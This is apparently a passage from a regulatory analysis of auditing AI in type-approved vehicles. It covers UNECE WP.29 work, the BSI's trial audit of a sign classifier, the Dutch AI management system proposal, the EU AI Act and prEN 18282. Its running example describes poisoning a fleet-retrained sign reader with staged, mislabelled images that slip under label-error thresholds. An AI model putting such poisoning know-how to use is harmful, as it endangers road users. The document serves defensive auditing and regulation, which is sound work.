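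At WP.29's March 2025 session, the United Kingdom, also on behalf of Germany, proposed an informal working group on AI. According to UNECE's *AI: Proposal to establish an informal working group* (2025), makers were already presenting vehicles in which AI performed safety-critical functions, while authorities and their technical services "lack a frame of reference for auditing such development processes". Canada, China, the EU, France, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States supported the proposal, and WP.29 agreed to set up the group. The EU's representative added that the group's work should not prejudge whether countries need to go further and draft requirements.

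The group has since compiled a catalogue of risks. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the April 2026 version has 23, including data poisoning. The United Kingdom proposed adding six that concern organisations, and three of these fit the example well: too little independence between the people who develop a model and those who verify it, ineffective control of changes, and poor management of the AI supply chain. According to a draft from the same month, current rules may need evaluation to deal with how makers test and update AI.

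The group sent WP.29 an unfinished working draft of its reference document in June 2026. WP.29 extended the group's mandate by a year, and a formal document is due in June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The group's drafting guidance from autumn 2026, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, calls for conceptual language and no prescriptive guidance. The document will therefore probably give auditors a shared vocabulary and a list of risks with examples of good practice, but no minimum number of images to inspect and no pass mark. Sweden's representative raised this gap in March 2026, when she supported the group's revised terms of reference but said that, in the longer term, somebody must clarify how authorities and technical services should assess AI, according to UNECE's *AI informal group* (2026).

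### The BSI's trial audit of a sign reader

Von Twickel (2023), in *Towards Secure AI Systems*, lists R155 and ISO/SAE 21434 among the automotive rules that largely lack features specific to AI. He reports that a project by Germany's BSI drew up 50 requirements to fill such gaps and tried assessing a classifier of German traffic signs against some of them. The classifier's ordinary accuracy was above 99%.

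The classifier failed two tests that required an accuracy of 90%. In simulated or recorded heavy rain, it was right on 2,031 of 2,580 images, or 78.7%. When the testers made small pixel changes calculated to mislead it, it was right on only 552, or 21.4%. It passed two other checks. The source code showed that the developers had divided their images into separate sets for training, testing and evaluation, and an analysis showed that the sign's digits, colours and shape influenced the classifier's answers.

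The corrupted model in the example could produce all four of these results. Dividing the fleet images into separate sets does not correct the false labels in any of them. The analysis of influential regions might reveal the attackers' mark, but only if the testers used a picture that contained it. The BSI's classifier had its two failures without any planted fault, so an auditor could not treat similar failures as a sign of poisoning. The trial is still a good reason to run the model, since no audit of documents would have shown how far the classifier's accuracy fell in the rain.

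eeNews Europe reported in *R&D project develops security guidelines for AI applications in cars* that the BSI wanted to turn this work into a modular technical guideline that WP.29 could use. In January 2025 the BSI submitted *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements* (2025) to GRVA. In July 2026 it published A5, a draft audit framework for AI in general. Its first criteria apply regardless of technology or use, according to the security consultancy usd, so an auditor of a sign reader would still have to work out how to apply them to fleet images.

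### Guidance on assessing datasets

WMG, an engineering department of the University of Warwick, has proposed guidance on the data themselves. GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial intelligence in vehicles* (2025) lists WMG's paper on assessing AI datasets for automated driving systems among the submissions to GRVA's September 2025 session. General standards on data quality exist, but the survey *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) notes that the automotive sector has not yet adopted them.

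Such an assessment might check whether the dataset covers enough countries, weather conditions and times of day, and whether the share of wrong labels is acceptable. In the example, the 400 staged images raise that share only from 2% to 2.02%, so the dataset would pass with almost any threshold. An assessment could catch the attack if it looked at how the errors cluster, for instance whether many of the wrong labels give 80 for a 30 sign and come from the same few signs.

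### Japan's and the European Commission's proposals for No. 185

Two proposals from October 2026 concern automated driving systems under UN Regulation No. 185, so they would not apply to the assistance function in the example. Japan's paper on end-to-end systems proposes identifying the issues, discussing them along with possible special requirements, and then considering amendments, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The paper lists lower dependence on detailed maps as one benefit of these systems, but relying less on the map also weakens it as a safeguard against misread signs.

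The European Commission's list of candidate amendments is longer. Besides the recovery plan for fleet-wide failures, it includes harmonised audits of the safety management system, mutual recognition of the resulting certificates, and an explicit link from monitoring results to corrective action and a review of the approval. This link would be the most useful for a retrained model. If cars misread one sign after a release, the authority would have a reason to review the approval as well as to check that the maker had replaced the model, while the recovery plan would help only after somebody had noticed the fault.

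The United Kingdom and its Vehicle Certification Agency have also raised the possibility of approving an automated driving system as a separate unit, which would let an authority audit the supplier directly. They list withheld information and unclear legal responsibility among the difficulties. Both problems also arise when a camera supplier trains the network and the carmaker labels the clips.

The working group for the second phase of No. 185 was due to hold its first session in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026. It has until January 2029 under its terms of reference to deliver draft proposals.

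### The Dutch proposal for an AI management system

The Netherlands has made the proposal that fits fleet retraining best. In its October 2026 presentation to the AI group, it suggests an AI management system alongside those for safety, cyber security and software updates. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the system would cover the data life cycle, model development, verification and validation, change control, and monitoring in operation. It would follow standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, the general standard for AI management systems, and avoid both special test procedures for AI products and re-approval of model updates.

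In the example, an authority would audit how clips enter the training set, who or what labels them, and what happens when the maker changes the rule. This audit would close much of the gap R156 leaves around training data. It would also end the argument over whether a staged drive is a cyber threat, because a data management process has to deal with false labels whatever their cause.

The drawback is that no authority would routinely examine a new model. Authorities don't examine most updates today either, but the maker must at least assess each time whether the update needs a type-approval extension. An AI management system that removed this assessment would have to be good enough to replace it.

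Manufacturers may resist a further certificate. In September 2026 OICA, CLEPA and CLCCR, the association of body and trailer builders, objected to the plan to make one authority responsible for both a manufacturer's management system and its type approvals. They argued that the same system would have to be approved two or three times, and that nobody had settled what happens to the other certificates if an authority challenges one of them. They preferred to let authorities agree among themselves on the use of a certificate. Adding a fourth management system, for AI, would make both problems worse, although the objection itself was not about AI.

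### Auditing the process or testing each model

The Dutch proposal is based on the view that auditing processes works better than testing products. There are good reasons for this view in the case of poisoned data. An authority that tests only the finished model lacks the attackers' images, which the maker holds. An auditor who understands the labelling rule can find its weakness before anyone exploits it, and fixing the rule protects every later model. An outside tester would have to start again each quarter without knowing what the mark looks like.

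Supporters of process audits also make a weaker argument, that checking every release would take too much work. If a Technical Service spent the full 17 days of the Italian procedure on every quarterly release, it would need 68 days a year for one vehicle type. It would be much simpler for an authority to keep a secret set of 100,000 labelled images and run each new model on them, which would take less than two minutes at 1,000 images a second. Most of the work would be collecting and labelling the images and keeping the set up to date.

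The best argument for testing each model is that a process that looks good on paper can still produce a bad one. The BSI's classifier failed in the rain even though its datasets were properly separated. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) argues that existing cybersecurity standards may not suit AI components, and proposes standardised audits of their resistance to specific threats, including poisoning. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) finds that regulators still lack practical ways to verify whether organisations comply with the many existing AI security standards. If so, another management standard could lead to more certificates but little new knowledge. Test results are also easier to compare between makers than an auditor's scores of 1 or 2.

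An authority has good reason to want a secret test set, which would catch a model that had become worse at night or with an older camera, but it would probably miss the backdoor. An audit that includes the training data has a better chance of finding it, provided that the auditors look at images as well as procedures.

Auditors could combine the two by running the maker's planted-image trials themselves. They would choose ten marks without telling the maker, prepare a poisoned copy of the training set for each, and mix in some clean copies. If the checks flag all ten poisoned copies, the auditors can be 95% confident that the checks catch at least 74% of attacks of that kind. If the checks flag only two, the maker has a serious problem, however complete its documents are. Staff who know about a trial will look harder than usual, so the result is likely to overstate somewhat how well the checks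 normally work.

### The EU AI Act and type-approved vehicles

The EU's AI Act expressly covers data poisoning. Article 15(5) requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks that try to manipulate the training data. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) tells carmakers that high-risk systems must also pass a conformity assessment before they enter the market and be monitored throughout their life.

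These duties do not apply directly to a sign reader in a type-approved car. The Act as adopted in 2024 lists the EU's vehicle approval law, Regulation 2018/858, and its general vehicle safety law, Regulation 2019/2144, in Section B of Annex I. For high-risk systems in products covered by Section B laws, Article 2(2) applies only a few of the Act's articles, and Article 15 is not one of them. Instead, the Act amended the two vehicle laws to require the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts certain further acts under them that concern AI safety components. The Commission proposed changes to the AI Act in November 2025, so a maker should check the consolidated text before relying on this.

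Future vehicle legislation can therefore apply the rule on poisoning to carmakers, but the Commission only has to "take into account" the rule and is free to adapt it. This duty binds only the Commission, so WP.29, which writes R155 and R156, does not have to follow the AI Act.

### What prEN 18282 would add

A draft European standard, prEN 18282, would give auditors more detail. CEN/CLC's *Artificial intelligence: Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), as the draft is titled, is meant to support Article 15(5). It has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling data poisoning. Other clauses cover the life-cycle events that trigger testing, tests of resistance to poisoning, acceptance criteria and documentation. R155 has no comparable provisions on training data.

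The draft also fits the staged drives better than R155 does. It defines cybersecurity for AI as resilience against malicious third parties who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, whether or not they break into anything. Its introduction uses the phrase "unauthorized third parties", so a maker could object that its customers have permission to drive past signs and upload clips. But they have no permission to change what the model reads, which is the kind of interference the draft describes.

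The draft standard applies to high-risk systems under the AI Act, although others can use it. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a maker can choose an alternative and justify it in the documentation. The draft does not guarantee protection against all attacks, and it leaves to other rules data governance, which includes much of the ordinary work on label quality.

CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, put the draft out for comment in May 2026, and the catalogue lists publication for 12 January 2027. Even after publication, an authority could not demand compliance with the standard under R155. The standard could still influence an audit, because one of R155's listed mitigations, M23, requires makers to follow cybersecurity best practices when developing software. A maker can now say that the industry has no agreed practice against poisoned training data, but once a European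 standard describes one, the auditor can ask why the maker does something else.
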